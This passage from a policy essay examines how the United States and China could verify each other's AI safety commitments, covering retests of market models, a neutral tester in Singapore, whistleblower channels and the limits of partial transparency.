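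Testers looking for a hidden ability would need the safeguards turned off, so a retest would be more intrusive than an observer's visit. Confidential computing, which the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have tried, might let testers do this without being given the model, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that it is secure against every method available to a state.

Retesting models sampled from the market works best against breaches the government did not authorize, because a company may sell a model without knowing what it can do. A government that wanted a hacking model for its own use would probably keep that version off the market, so testers could not sample it.

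### A tester in a third country

If neither government will give the other's testers such access, both might give it to a third country. Singapore is a plausible choice because it has good relations with both and has had an AI safety institute, based at Nanyang Technological University, since 2024. In 2025, researchers from both countries attended a conference there that produced a shared list of priorities for AI safety research.

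Each government could supply part of the test and let the Singaporeans add questions that neither government had seen. Both governments would receive the same report on the same day, whatever the result, so neither could commission a test and publish the result only if the model passed.

Kydd's work on mediators suggests that Singapore might soften an embarrassing finding to avoid offending either of two such important partners. The agreement could limit the report to raw scores and leave the conclusions to the two governments. Singapore has its own reason to find unsanctioned breaches, since criminals could use a dangerous model against its banks, but it would have less reason to expose a secret military project and no means of finding one.

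The tested states would have to trust Singapore to protect their companies' secrets. Each would worry that the other's spies had penetrated the institute, so the developers might keep the weights in their own countries and allow only remote access. A small institute would probably need outside help to build tests as demanding as Britain's hardest cyber range. Xiao proposes third countries only as places for experts to meet, but Harack et al. and the UN board discuss neutral data centres where such tests could take place.

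Britain has tested both OpenAI's models and Kimi K3, but Beijing would hardly regard it as neutral. Using an independent auditor inside the United States might at least show that the evidence did not come from the White House. The Center for American Progress notes that an Illinois law will require third-party audits of frontier models from January 2028. A Chinese commentary demanded such audits before the September talks, but Beijing could still object that American companies would probably choose and pay the auditors.

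### Employees who report violations

A whistleblower can reveal what a government or company has kept out of every test. The UN board lists whistleblower protection as a way for employees to attest credibly to their employers' claims. On this view, an employee could either confirm that a test took place as described or report that it did not.

The chance that a secret comes out depends heavily on how many people know it. Suppose 100 employees know of a breach, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one reports it that year is 63 percent. If legal protection for whistleblowers raises each employee's chance to 3 percent, the overall chance rises to 95 percent. If only ten people know, the same protection raises the overall chance from about 10 percent to 26 percent. These rates are invented, and a state would choose loyal staff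 for a secret project, so the true chance in a state-backed breach could be much lower.

Whistleblowers have some protection on both sides. California protects employees of large developers who report catastrophic risks, and the European Commission opened a channel for reporting breaches of the AI Act in November 2025. China's State Council called in 2019 for systems to reward and protect insiders who report serious violations or major hidden dangers. These measures all serve domestic enforcement. An employee who gave a rival government details of a secret model could face prosecution in the United States or China, possibly for espionage.

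A whistleblower channel would help a foreign government only if it led to someone outside the employee's own state, such as an international body that both governments recognised. Both governments would have to promise not to punish people who used it, and the employee might need somewhere safe to live. Few measures would put more secrets at risk, because nobody can limit in advance what the employee will disclose. Intelligence services could also plant false reports to embarrass a rival or provoke an intrusive investigation.

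In a more modest version, the channel would stay domestic, but the regulator would publish how many reports it received, how many it investigated and how many led to action. Foreign officials would learn whether people used the channel, though they would still have to trust the regulator's figures.

### Trust or cover

Supporters of gradual transparency think that small steps can come before trust. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that an alert system does not require strategic trust, only an acknowledgement that both countries are vulnerable. The Center for American Progress quotes Helen Toner, head of the research centre CSET, who argues that one way for Washington to influence China is "just to honestly show what we're observing" and what it is doing in response. The nuclear experiment of 1988 supports this approach, because its measurements addressed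 a specific technical dispute and a working agreement followed.

Sceptics can point out that governments choose which measures to accept. A state with a secret military model could publish its civilian tests, print model fingerprints on certificates and welcome retests of its chatbots without risking discovery of the military model. Its openness might persuade foreigners to look less closely. Before 1991, Iraq's declared nuclear material was in order while its secret programme continued elsewhere.

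This objection is right that none of the tests can examine an undeclared model. Such a model has no certificate to publish and will not be on the list that inspectors sample from. Only an employee, or an accident too large to hide, might reveal it. The UN board and Harack and colleagues also describe a tradeoff between transparency and security, since information that would reassure a rival could also help it. In July, Jeannette Chu said that AI talks could help Washington find China's vulnerabilities, Chow reported. Her remark gives Beijing a reason to decline even when it has no breach to hide.

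Partial transparency is still useful, despite the danger that people will treat openness about one set of models as evidence about another. If Beijing let foreigners retest every public chatbot and all of them passed, American officials should worry less about public chatbots, but they should not change their estimate of what a military laboratory was doing or spend less on finding out.

Refusals can also be informative if officials consider what the government would have risked by agreeing. A government that keeps foreign observers out of its most advanced laboratory may only be protecting trade secrets. A refusal to print a model's code on a certificate, or to say how many models had failed, would be much harder to explain innocently.
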